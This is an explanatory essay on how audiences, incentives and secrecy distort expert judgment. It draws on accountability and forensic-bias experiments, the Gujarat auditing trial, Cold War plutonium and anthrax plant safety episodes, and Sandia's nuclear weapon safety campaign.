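In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to someone else. Findings in this field seemed to conflict, since some accountable people just adopted the position their audience would accept, some thought more carefully, and some became defensive. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger proposed in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989) that the response depends on whether people know the audience's views and whether they have already taken a position.

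The researchers asked 325 people about affirmative action, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their answers to another participant in a taped discussion. The researchers told some of them that this person was liberal, others that the person was conservative, and the rest nothing about the person's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half wrote down their thoughts afterward.

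Both measures in the table run from 1 to 7. A higher opinion score means a more liberal opinion, and a higher complexity score means the person recognized and connected more sides of an issue in their written thoughts.

| Expected listener | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
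| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Participants who wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions shifted toward the views of the listener they expected. The published test statistics imply shifts of about three-quarters of a standard deviation toward the liberal listener and three-fifths toward the conservative. The shift toward the conservative may be smaller because most participants were already liberal. People who knew nothing about the listener's views hardly changed their opinions but thought in more complex ways, apparently because they were preparing for objections from either side. Among people who had already marked their opinions, being accountable to a listener made their written thoughts simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right.

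Participants shifted their opinions toward the listener's only after spending time thinking. Those who marked their opinions straight away barely moved, although they also knew the listener's politics. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the shift to be more or less automatic. The participants who spent time thinking also wrote notes that tilted toward the listener's views, although the researchers had promised to keep the notes confidential. People expecting a liberal listed 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones per issue, compared with 1.75 and 0.78 in the anonymous group. When the researchers controlled for this tilt, the shift in opinions shrank but did not disappear.

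So some of the conformity was in people's reasoning, not just in what they were willing to say. An analyst who had shifted in this way would sincerely believe the reasons they gave for the answer policymakers wanted. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that people move toward an audience's views sometimes without noticing and sometimes deliberately, and that some return to their earlier views once the audience has gone. The 1989 experiment can't distinguish these groups because it recorded opinions only while participants still expected the conversation.

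The defensive response is relevant to agencies that have already published a judgment. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision makers put the most money into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a skeptical board. This resembles Rovner's account of agency leaders who would not reopen their prewar judgments on Iraq.

The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about intelligence analysis. Opinions on the death penalty can't be checked against the facts, so the experiment shows that people shifted their positions but not that they became less accurate.

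### Agreeing with the person who pays

Tetlock's participants could gain only an easier conversation from the listener. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, added a financial incentive. They put 500 undergraduates in Lyon into groups of one manager and three workers. Everyone first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and a proposal to legalize illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. The workers then answered two trivia questions, and the manager gave 10 points to one worker and 5 to each of the others.

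In the main version, workers saw one of the manager's ratings and could change their own before the manager saw it. When the two ratings differed, workers moved theirs closer to the manager's 56.6 percent of the time. In another version, where chance decided who got the larger payment, they did so 31.6 percent of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points measures conformity for gain. The rest suggests that many people move toward the opinion of someone of higher status even when it earns them nothing, although workers moved away from the manager's rating in 8.5 percent of these cases.

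In Prendergast's theory of yes men, a boss rewards agreement as a sign of careful work. That can't be why the managers in this experiment rewarded it, because a worker's taste in reggae doesn't predict trivia scores. When workers couldn't change their ratings, having the opinion closest to the manager's among the three workers raised the chance of the larger payment by about 22 percentage points. The advantage fell to about 10 points when they could, so managers discounted agreement that might be flattery but didn't ignore it.

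Robin and colleagues also tested remedies. When they tied the managers' pay to the workers' trivia scores, managers gave more weight to performance, but workers conformed about as often as before. Charging workers one point to change a rating had a much larger effect, raising the share who left their opinion unchanged from 37 to 64 percent. People who felt strongly about an issue also conformed less. The workers were competing for an extra 5 points a round, worth about 28 euro cents, so the experiment shows that a small reward can lead people to change an opinion when doing so is free. It is weaker evidence about experts whose reputations depend on their answers.

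### Experts hired by one side

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists have professional reputations, and their ethical codes require them to be impartial. Yet in real American trials, experts for the prosecution and the defense tend to score the same offender differently. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, or experts may start to lean once a side has hired them. The same ambiguity arises when a leader appoints a new intelligence chief and the estimates change.

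Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, separated these explanations by deceiving 108 experts. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how they did it. The experts received free training in two standard tests of how dangerous an offender is, the Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99. Three weeks later they returned for what they thought was paid consulting, at $100 a file. A real lawyer spoke to each expert for 15 minutes, claiming to represent the prosecution in half of the conversations and the defense in the other half. The experts then all scored the same offenders, and only four guessed that it was an experiment.

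On each of the three main cases, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave psychopathy scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. That is a large gap for this test, because in research settings two people scoring the same offender come within two points of each other 92 percent of the time. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that size in that direction in fewer than 3 percent of pairs. The effect was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment.

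The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference that size would mean that the prosecution's expert gave the higher score in about 73 percent of random pairings, compared with 50 percent if nobody were biased. Not every expert showed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. It is therefore clear in the averages, but no one could tell from a single high score whether the expert who gave it was biased.

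The experts didn't recognize the problem in themselves either. When the researchers sent them the results, they agreed that it existed but attributed it to other groups. Public employees suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans. This makes it more plausible that the CIA analysts who told Gates about distortion in the next branch over were seeing a real problem in their colleagues and missing it in themselves.

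Choosing sympathetic experts can add to the effect of hiring them. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases from the defense but not the prosecution, and as a group they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defense. Self-selection was limited, since 140 said they would accept work from either side or the court.

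The quality of the evidence also seems to matter. *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a study of child abuse cases in which experts hired by the prosecution emphasized points that helped their side when the police had interviewed the child fairly well. When the interview was full of leading questions, these experts emphasized points that helped the defense. Despite the paper's title, this suggests that experts stop favoring the side that hired them when the evidence is blatantly bad. It fits the idea that analysts yield to pressure mainly where the evidence is weak.

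Later experiments have produced weaker and less consistent effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous abuse case, along with a letter from the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly. But when participants listed the evidence they found most compelling, those working for the defense chose more that undermined the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the sample was smaller than planned. Otzipka and Volbert also report that two earlier teams had both used one set of letters to try to induce bias, and only one team had succeeded.

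Half of the German participants used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. The user lists all the evidence in a grid, marks whether each item fits each possible explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique made no significant difference to which evidence people emphasized. This was only one test on one case, but Otzipka and Volbert found mixed results in earlier research on the technique too. It may help little because the user still has to decide what goes into the grid and how to mark it.

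### Auditing factories in Gujarat

All these experiments were short, and most of the participants would never meet their audience again. A two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat studied auditors doing their ordinary jobs for clients they hoped to keep. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly audit from a private firm, which visited three times and measured the pollution. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

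The regulator hardly checked auditors' work, although the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for an inaccurate report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000.

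The trial covered 473 factories, and the researchers randomly chose about half for a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to a random sample and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks.

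Under the old system, audits were 29 percentage points more likely than rechecks to show that a factory complied with the limit for a pollutant. The new system cut these false reports by 23 points, or about 80 percent. The same auditors reported more honestly at factories under the new system than at factories that had hired them directly, so the arrangement caused the false reports, not a few crooked firms. Pollution also fell by roughly as much as the auditors' reported readings had risen, mostly at the worst polluters. Gujarat later adopted the reforms, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

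Because the researchers changed several things at once, the trial can't show how much each contributed. Switching to accuracy pay in the second year seems to have had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomize the timing of the switch.

Duflo and colleagues also found two patterns that could help detect distortion elsewhere. Auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, and this pattern persisted under the new system, though they lied less. Many of the false readings also fell just below the legal limit. Hundreds of readings bunched under a limit could not be a coincidence, but intelligence agencies rarely produce that many comparable numbers, and a single number just under a ceiling, like the low end of the agreed count of enemy forces in Vietnam, could be there by chance.

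### From factories to secret estimates

Intelligence analysts have more at stake than anyone in these studies, but it isn't obvious whether that makes them more or less likely to conform. A student changes a rating for 28 cents, and an auditor may lose a client. An analyst who displeases a president may lose a career, but one who misjudges an enemy may get people killed. Analysts' training in objectivity should also help them resist pressure, though a 15-minute talk with a lawyer was enough to shift the average scores of the forensic experts, who had similar norms.

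Secrecy probably makes the problem worse. In Gujarat, an engineer with no stake in the result could visit the factory and take another sample. Few outsiders can see the evidence behind a secret estimate, and most of the people who have access to it work for the same government. They have usually heard the president's speeches too, so it is hard to find a reviewer who doesn't know which answer is welcome.

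Rechecking also works only on things that someone can measure again. Kent distinguished the factual base of an estimate from the conjecture on top of it. Before the Iraq war, someone could have checked the CIA's figure for the wall thickness of Zippe's centrifuge rotors by asking Zippe, and the figure would have failed the check. But no such check was possible for the paragraph Helms deleted in 1969, on whether Soviet leaders would try for a first-strike capability. The Gujarat results are therefore encouraging about the factual base but offer almost no evidence about the conjecture.

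None of these studies tested working intelligence analysts, but an agency could adapt the forensic experiment fairly easily. It would give two groups of analysts copies of one old file with different cover notes, one hinting that the reader hopes for a high estimate and the other a low one. The difference between the groups' average estimates would show how far the hints had moved them, even if nobody knew the right answer. The agency might be able to run the experiment only once. After the forensic study, Boccaccini said that even if the team ran a follow-up without deception, nobody would believe it.

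## Safety staff in secret plutonium and germ-weapon plants

Nobody outside the government could recheck pollution levels at the Cold War's secret weapons plants the way engineers did at the factories in Gujarat. People living near the plants often didn't know there was anything to measure.

Safety staff at these plants worked under production pressure, the demand to meet output or schedule targets. Staff at most factories face it too, but there inspectors, courts, newspapers and angry neighbors counter it. At a plutonium plant, the same government ordered the product, paid the staff, set the safety limits and decided what the public could know. Safety measures slowed the production of something the government badly wanted, and they mostly protected people who didn't know they were at risk, so the safety staff had to argue for them almost alone.

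### Parker's independence at Hanford

Hanford, in Washington State, began making plutonium for American bombs in 1944. Its reactors irradiated uranium fuel, and chemical plants dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released iodine-131, a radioactive gas that collects in the thyroid. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so Hanford could release less by letting the fuel sit longer before dissolving it, but that delayed the plutonium.

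In the Department of Energy interview *Tenure at Oak Ridge and Move to Hanford*, Carl Gamertsfelder recalled that Herbert Parker, whom he assisted, insisted on not working for anyone responsible for producing plutonium. Parker led the radiation safety group at Hanford. Managers put the group in the Medical Division instead, though its members stayed on the payroll of Du Pont, which ran the plant for the Army.

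Parker began lobbying for longer cooling as soon as his group learned how much iodine was escaping. The first fuel had cooled for about 35 days, and the time eventually rose to 80 or 90. Fuel cooled for 90 days contains less than a hundredth of the iodine it had at 35 days. From 1948, scrubbers removed about nine-tenths of the remaining iodine from the exhaust. By 1949, daily iodine releases had fallen by a factor of 1,000 from their wartime peak, according to ACHRE, a 1990s presidential committee that investigated radiation experiments.

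Parker's warning worked, but his place in the organization may not have been the main reason. Hanford had released nearly 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine by the end of 1947. That year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the bomb program from the Army. The AEC was less impatient for plutonium than the Army had been, and its advisers judged that wartime risks were "no longer appropriate".

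During the war Du Pont proposed a practice evacuation, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, refused because he thought it would destroy the site's secrecy. Bad news could also be softened before it reached the Army. Parker sent the plant manager a weekly report, which an assistant condensed for the Army. Gamertsfelder joked that the condensed version always read, "Everything's fine this week, and next week it will be better."

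### The Green Run

In 1949 the Air Force wanted to learn how to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the gases they released. Hanford's releases had become too small to practice on, since airborne instruments could detect them no more than two miles away. On October 25 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which now ran the plant, agreed to a deliberate release. Workers would dissolve "green" fuel that had barely cooled, with the scrubbers turned off.

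They did so on the night of December 2, and roughly 8,000 curies of iodine went up the stack. At first the wind carried it north over nearly empty country. At about 2 a.m. the wind died, then reversed and blew toward the towns of Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. Some vegetation readings reached 400 times the level then considered permissible for permanent contamination.

Jack Healy, a member of the safety staff who worked for Parker and planned the test, gave the order to start. In the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995), he denied that the Air Force had pressed him. He had already postponed the test because of the weather and worried that the iodine would decay if he waited any longer, so he was under schedule pressure even though nobody applied it. Healy didn't know that the fuel had cooled for 16 days instead of the planned 20, which left about 40 percent more iodine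 in it. He was speaking 45 years after the test and warned that his memory was fallible.

Healy recalled no objection from Parker before the test. Neither man knew that cows pass iodine from contaminated grass into milk, and so to children. Healy thought Parker would have fought the test if he had known. Afterward Parker called the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his group "would resist a proposed repetition of the tests". This was unwelcome advice from a plant employee, and it is evidence that secrecy had not made the safety staff compliant. The harm was probably small, since ACHRE's estimate implies about a 1-in-25 chance of a single death among 30,000 people exposed.

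### Studying the neighbors without telling them

Hanford's scientists investigated the danger to people nearby. In 1946 one of them, Karl Herde, visited farms with two security agents, posing as an Agriculture Department expert with a new instrument for testing the "health and vigor" of livestock. He was really measuring the iodine in the animals' thyroids, and he took the important readings while the agents distracted the farmers.

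In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to fishing. Officials worried about public relations, and they feared that contamination figures would let the Soviet Union work out how much plutonium Hanford was making. The second worry was a real security concern, but a warning to anglers needn't have included any figures. Hanford did not warn the public until many years later.

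The same year, radioactive ruthenium particles escaped from one of the chemical plants and settled over much of the site. Parker (1954), in *Control of Ground Contamination*, explained how Hanford would keep workers out of the affected areas, which took about 17,000 warning signs. In a second memo, on the towns outside the site, he calculated that if everyone in Richland lay naked on the ground for a day, probably no more than one person would suffer an effect, at worst like the touch of a lighted match head. He concluded that "nothing is to be gained by informing the public".

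Parker had evidence for much of this. His staff had tested 2,500 peaches and 1,500 apples, among other crops, and found no particles. But they hadn't tested the kidneys and livers of local cattle, because they could not get any "without risk of exciting too much comment". Parker reasoned that people eat little kidney and liver, so it seemed "safe to assume" that the danger was insignificant. He may well have been right, but fear of publicity had kept him from collecting evidence, and he assumed the answer that suited the plant. A reader who saw only his conclusion couldn't tell which parts rested on measurements.

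### Windscale: filters, fire and the Penney report

Britain built two reactors, or piles, at Windscale on the northwest coast of England to make plutonium for its own bomb. Fans cooled each pile by blowing air through it and up a chimney about 400 feet high. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research laboratory, insisted on filters to catch radioactive dust. Construction was already under way, so the builders had to put the filters at the top of the chimneys, and skeptics called the filters Cockcroft's Folly.

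By the mid-1950s the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban testing. This required more plutonium, as well as tritium, a form of hydrogen that the piles could make from lithium. Engineers made several changes that each increased output but left less room for error. They had already trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans, because the aluminum absorbed neutrons that the piles needed. Now they added cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy, which burns easily, and used slightly enriched fuel. They also ran the piles for longer between the shutdowns needed to release energy that built up in the graphite.

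Operators released the stored energy by heating the pile gently. In October 1957 they heated Pile No. 1, thought the release was dying away, and heated it again. On October 10 they found the fuel on fire, and the next day they put it out with water. In testimony that Daxue Sun quotes, one operator told the inquiry that they had "done this reheating several times before with no serious ill effects". He seems to have been reassured by past success rather than to have held back a warning.

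The fire released about 20,000 curies of iodine. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, but a good deal of the iodine passed through as vapor. Cockcroft had won a safety argument inside a secret program with an urgent deadline, and this limited the damage. But he ran the research laboratory, so his success is weak evidence of how an ordinary safety officer would have fared. The authorities also acted on the danger from milk, which Hanford's staff had missed eight years earlier. They confiscated milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023).

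Sir William Penney, who led the official inquiry, also led the group that designed Britain's bombs and used the material Windscale made. An MP asked for a further inquiry under someone less closely involved in that work (Hansard, 1957). Penney's committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits in nine days, according to the journal record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*. It blamed the accident mainly on the second heating. That finding was less damaging to the weapons program than blaming the new cartridges would have been, but it may have been an honest reading of the evidence. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the official historian Lorna Arnold reviewed the secret papers three decades later and concluded that the precise cause was still unclear.

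The report's frankness alarmed the prime minister, Harold Macmillan. He was about to restore Britain's wartime atomic partnership with the United States, and Arnold told Times Higher Education that Macmillan feared the accident would help American opponents of the partnership. He withheld the full report. On November 8 he told the Commons that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" and presented what Hansard records as a "less technical version", which Penney's committee had prepared. Papers released in January 1988 showed that Macmillan had ordered the report rewritten after warnings that the original would damage confidence in the nuclear industry, according to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988).

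### Mayak: a river, a tank and thirty years of silence

The Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, opened in 1948 and soon produced more liquid waste than it could store. Its managers poured about three million curies of radioactive waste into the small Techa River, mostly between 1949 and 1951, instead of stopping plutonium production until they had built more tanks. Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time, and 17,245 workers received overdoses of radiation between 1948 and 1958, according to the Environment & Society Portal.

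Mayak built a proper waste store in 1953, only after some people downstream who drank from the river had fallen ill, according to EBSCO's *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion* (2024). Big Think estimates that residents of the nearest villages received roughly 1,000 times the dose of Americans living near Hanford. Secrecy and pressure to produce can't by themselves explain the difference, because both plants operated under them. Hanford's safety group had real influence over releases, and Mayak's managers evidently accepted much greater harm.

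Workers also had personal reasons to stay quiet. In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, Brown describes the closed city beside the plant, where employees signed oaths of secrecy and enjoyed higher pay and better housing, schools and health care than other Soviet citizens. An engineer who caused trouble risked losing all these benefits.

On September 29, 1957, eleven days before the Windscale fire, a waste tank exploded with the force of about 70 tons of TNT. According to Amusing Planet's *Kyshtym* (2019), the tank's cooling system had failed unnoticed, so nobody had a warning to pass on. The blast released about 20 million curies. Most of it fell near the tank, and a cloud carried the rest across the countryside. Local newspapers speculated that the strange colors in the sky were polar lights.

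The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until 1989. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in a British magazine in 1976, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. His industry had nothing to gain from news of a nuclear disaster, but he may also have sincerely doubted a report that hardly anyone in the West could check.

### Sverdlovsk: the filter and the meat

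In the spring of 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. A military plant there made anthrax for weapons, although the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 banning such weapons. Warrior Maven's *This Was One of the World's Worst Bio Weapons Mishaps* quotes an account of the accident by Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons program who later defected. In his account, a technician removed a clogged filter and left a note that it needed replacing. The supervisor didn't record this in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. If Alibek is right, the technician gave a warning, but it was lost in the handover between shifts at a busy plant.

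Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes showing that victims had inhaled the spores. They published their findings in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military plant. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat could hardly explain.

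The secrecy also interfered with the emergency response. The local Communist Party chief, who had apparently heard only of a leak of hazardous material, ordered workers to scrub trees and hose down roofs. This stirred settled spores back into the air, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* (2020).

American intelligence had blamed the military plant at Sverdlovsk from early on. That conclusion was correct, and it also suited a government eager to expose Soviet cheating. Meselson was skeptical at first. The National Security Archive suggests that the agencies' accusations about "yellow rain", an alleged Soviet toxin weapon, added to his doubts because they turned out to be unsubstantiated.

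### Bent, ignored or hidden

| Episode | What happened to the warning | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, practice evacuation | Made and overruled | Neglect |
| Hanford, Green Run | Not made until afterward | Ignorance; no sign of politicization |
| Hanford, river fish | Made but hidden | Concealment |
| Hanford, cattle organs | Never made, because nobody took samples | Concealment that affected the assessment |
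| Windscale, reheating | Apparently never made | Overconfidence under production pressure |
| Windscale, Penney report | Made but hidden | Concealment, then politicization of the public version |
| Mayak, river | Managers acted only after people fell ill | Neglect and concealment |
| Mayak, tank | Never made | Neglect of the equipment, then concealment |
| Sverdlovsk, filter | Made but lost | Negligence |
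| Sverdlovsk, cause of deaths | Made but hidden | Concealment and a false official finding |

Few of these cases involve anyone pressing a safety officer to change a judgment. Rovner's oversell model suggests this is because leaders bend assessments that they need to show to someone, and a government that can keep a report secret has no need to rewrite it. The two clearest examples of an altered official account came from accidents that the authorities couldn't hide completely. Macmillan had to explain why farmers were pouring away their milk, and Soviet officials had to explain dozens of deaths in a large city. After the Mayak accident, the government was able to say nothing for three decades.

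The surviving evidence probably makes concealment look more common than politicization. Hidden reports can turn up in an archive, as thousands of pages from Hanford did in 1986, but if an engineer decided not to write a warning, there is no document to find. Parker's memo on the cattle is unusual because he wrote down what he had chosen not to find out, and why. He had gained some independence from the people who made plutonium, but not from the officials who decided what the public could know. The United States did not give outside boards the power to examine such plants until years later.

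## Nuclear weapon safety engineers and the creation of outside overseers

Parker won longer cooling times at Hanford partly because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could by then wait for its plutonium. In 1974, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, who design the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, gave the less convenient warning that bombs already loaded on alert aircraft might explode in an accident. The government took one of the worst of these weapons off alert in 1990.

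### How a fire could arm a bomb

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that only a single switch, which happened to stay off, prevented a full nuclear explosion. In crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in several bombs went off and scattered plutonium. After the Greenland crash, the military required that new weapons have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident.

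A nuclear weapon needs an electrical signal to fire its detonators. Older designs relied on open switches and gaps between circuits to keep stray current away. A Sandia group under Stan Spray burned, baked and crushed components to test these safeguards and found that they sometimes failed. Fire could create unintended electrical connections. Fiberglass circuit boards are insulators, but they can conduct electricity when charred. The solder in a heat-sensitive fuse was supposed to melt and break the circuit, but it could flow back and reconnect the wires.

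Sandia National Laboratories developed its solution through a safety program it began in 1968, according to its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*. Engineers isolated the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier. Current could get through only at a "strong link", a tough switch that closes only when it receives a pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit would be very unlikely to produce. Inside the barrier they put a "weak link", a part that the bomb needs to work and that fails early in a fire. Suppose the weak link fails at 300 degrees and the strong link at 600. As long as both heat up together, the bomb is disabled before stray current can get in.

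The safeguard still depended on how crews used the weapon. Two versions of the B61 bomb met the new requirements only while an override for the special signal stayed in its normal position.

### Sixteen years of briefings

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He read the accident reports and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He required the new safeguards in every new design and, with his vice president, Glenn Fowler, proposed a safety retrofit for the older weapons. Some Sandia managers objected that the retrofit would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money should go to research. A senior Atomic Energy Commission official was also unconvinced.

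Fowler then put the warning in a letter, which *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates to the fall of 1974. Peurifoy recalled that "fireworks erupted in Washington" because officials could no longer claim they hadn't known. Donald Cotter, an official who had once worked at Sandia, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

Officials don't seem to have asked Sandia to change its findings. They left the bombs where they were, which makes this a case of neglect, as Rovner's oversell model would predict for a dispute out of public view.

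From 1975 Spray carried charred circuit boards to briefings to show what fire had done to them. By 1990 more than 5,000 people outside Sandia had seen the demonstration. Spray remembered most audiences as receptive, but the retrofits stalled over budgets and bureaucracy. The engineers had more success with new weapons, because Peurifoy and his colleague Bill Stevens could refuse to sign the release of any design that lacked the safeguards. The first bombs with them entered the stockpile in 1976.

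The best argument for leaving the older weapons alone was their record. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, told a House committee chairman in 1990 that the weapons' nuclear safety record had been "perfect" (Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*). That was true, but it was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The United States had at least 31 major nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1968. Even if each had carried a 2 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, which is 20,000 times the limit the military set in 1968, the country would have had a 53 percent chance of avoiding one altogether.

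The laboratories also had interests of their own. The chairman had asked Kidder how far safety improvements would require more nuclear tests, so safety warnings could strengthen the case for continued testing. The laboratories' 1990 warnings therefore call for some caution. Such caution applies less to Peurifoy's original proposal, which mainly concerned electrical parts and which Sandia's managers expected to cost them research money.

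### Why the engineers persisted and why it took so long

Stevens, who ran Sandia's weapon safety department, describes a laboratory with steady funding where most engineers expected to stay for life. If a flaw turned up in a weapon years later, the laboratory would call back its designers. Peurifoy worked there for 39 years, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Military officers and Pentagon appointees moved on much sooner. This probably helped the engineers outlast their opponents, but it also meant they had to keep persuading new ones.

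Peurifoy was also hard to dismiss as an obstacle to production. Stevens writes that Sandia treated delivery dates as absolute and, to his knowledge, never missed one. When critics challenged that record, Peurifoy and a colleague documented that other agencies had caused every delay.

Inside the system, though, most of the people the engineers could reach had no strong reason to act. In 1988 Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a federal review. Moe's report criticized the handling of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried, and officials resisted this criticism too. When Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia in 1989, Peurifoy briefed him for half an hour, and Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. Peurifoy received a poor performance rating the same year. In the spring of 1990 he was a key source for a series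 of *Washington Post* articles, and in June the defense secretary took the SRAM-A off alert.

The House Armed Services Committee appointed Drell and two other physicists to investigate. In December 1990 their report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes 1990), described a risk of accidents that could scatter plutonium or "even generate a nuclear yield". The panel recommended the new safeguards for the whole stockpile. John Foster, the former Pentagon research chief, had warned about the Soviet SS-9 in 1969. He had no obvious wish to make American weapons look bad, so his agreement counts for more than a disarmament campaigner's would.

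The end of the Cold War makes it hard to say how much persuasion achieved. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reports that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved by 1995, largely through the retirement of old weapons. The managers who said in 1974 that newer weapons would replace the old ones were eventually right, but the old ones stayed on alert in the meantime. Peurifoy told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver. He had obeyed the secrecy rules for most of his career, and the breakthrough came only after what he knew had reached a senator and a newspaper.

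### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

The AEC had a similar conflict over civilian reactors, because Congress had told it in 1954 both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1969 Arthur Tamplin, a scientist at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, reviewed a claim that fallout from weapons tests had killed about 400,000 babies. He thought the number was nearer 4,000. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but urged him to publish his own estimate separately, in a specialist journal, which he refused to do.

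Tamplin and John Gofman, who had founded Livermore's biomedical program, calculated that if everyone in the country received the average dose the rules allowed, 32,000 more people would die of cancer each year. The Atomic Energy Commission answered, correctly, that reactors released far less than the limit. But in 1971 it proposed much stricter limits for reactors. The next year a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated 3,000 to 15,000 deaths at the allowed dose and called the existing limit needlessly high. Gofman and Tamplin had probably overstated the risk, but they were right that the limit was too loose.

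Tamplin lost most of his staff. Gofman lost funding for his cancer research and left the laboratory in 1973. The AEC denied retaliating. It controlled both men's budgets, so retaliation is plausible but not proven.

The AEC's doubters were heard more fully in 1972, when the agency held public hearings on its rules for emergency reactor cooling. Reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho, much of the emergency water had escaped through the break. The AEC expected the hearings to last a few weeks, but they ran into 1973 because opponents led by the Union of Concerned Scientists could cross-examine witnesses. Under questioning, specialists from the AEC's own laboratories voiced doubts about the calculations behind the rules.

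The AEC tightened the rules at the end of 1973. Larger tests several years later showed that the core stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted, so the worst fears were wrong. But the specialists' doubts were reasonable given the evidence they had, and they entered the public record only because of hostile lawyers.

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave civilian regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could refuse or suspend a reactor's license. The American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) describes a 2025 letter in which three House Democrats recalled that lawmakers wanted to end the conflict of interest "in part to increase public confidence" in the industry's safety.

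### A board that can advise but not command

The 1974 law left the two roles combined at the weapons plants, which passed to what became the Energy Department. The department made nuclear materials and weapons and oversaw its own safety. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) quotes a passage in which the law still describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of these plants.

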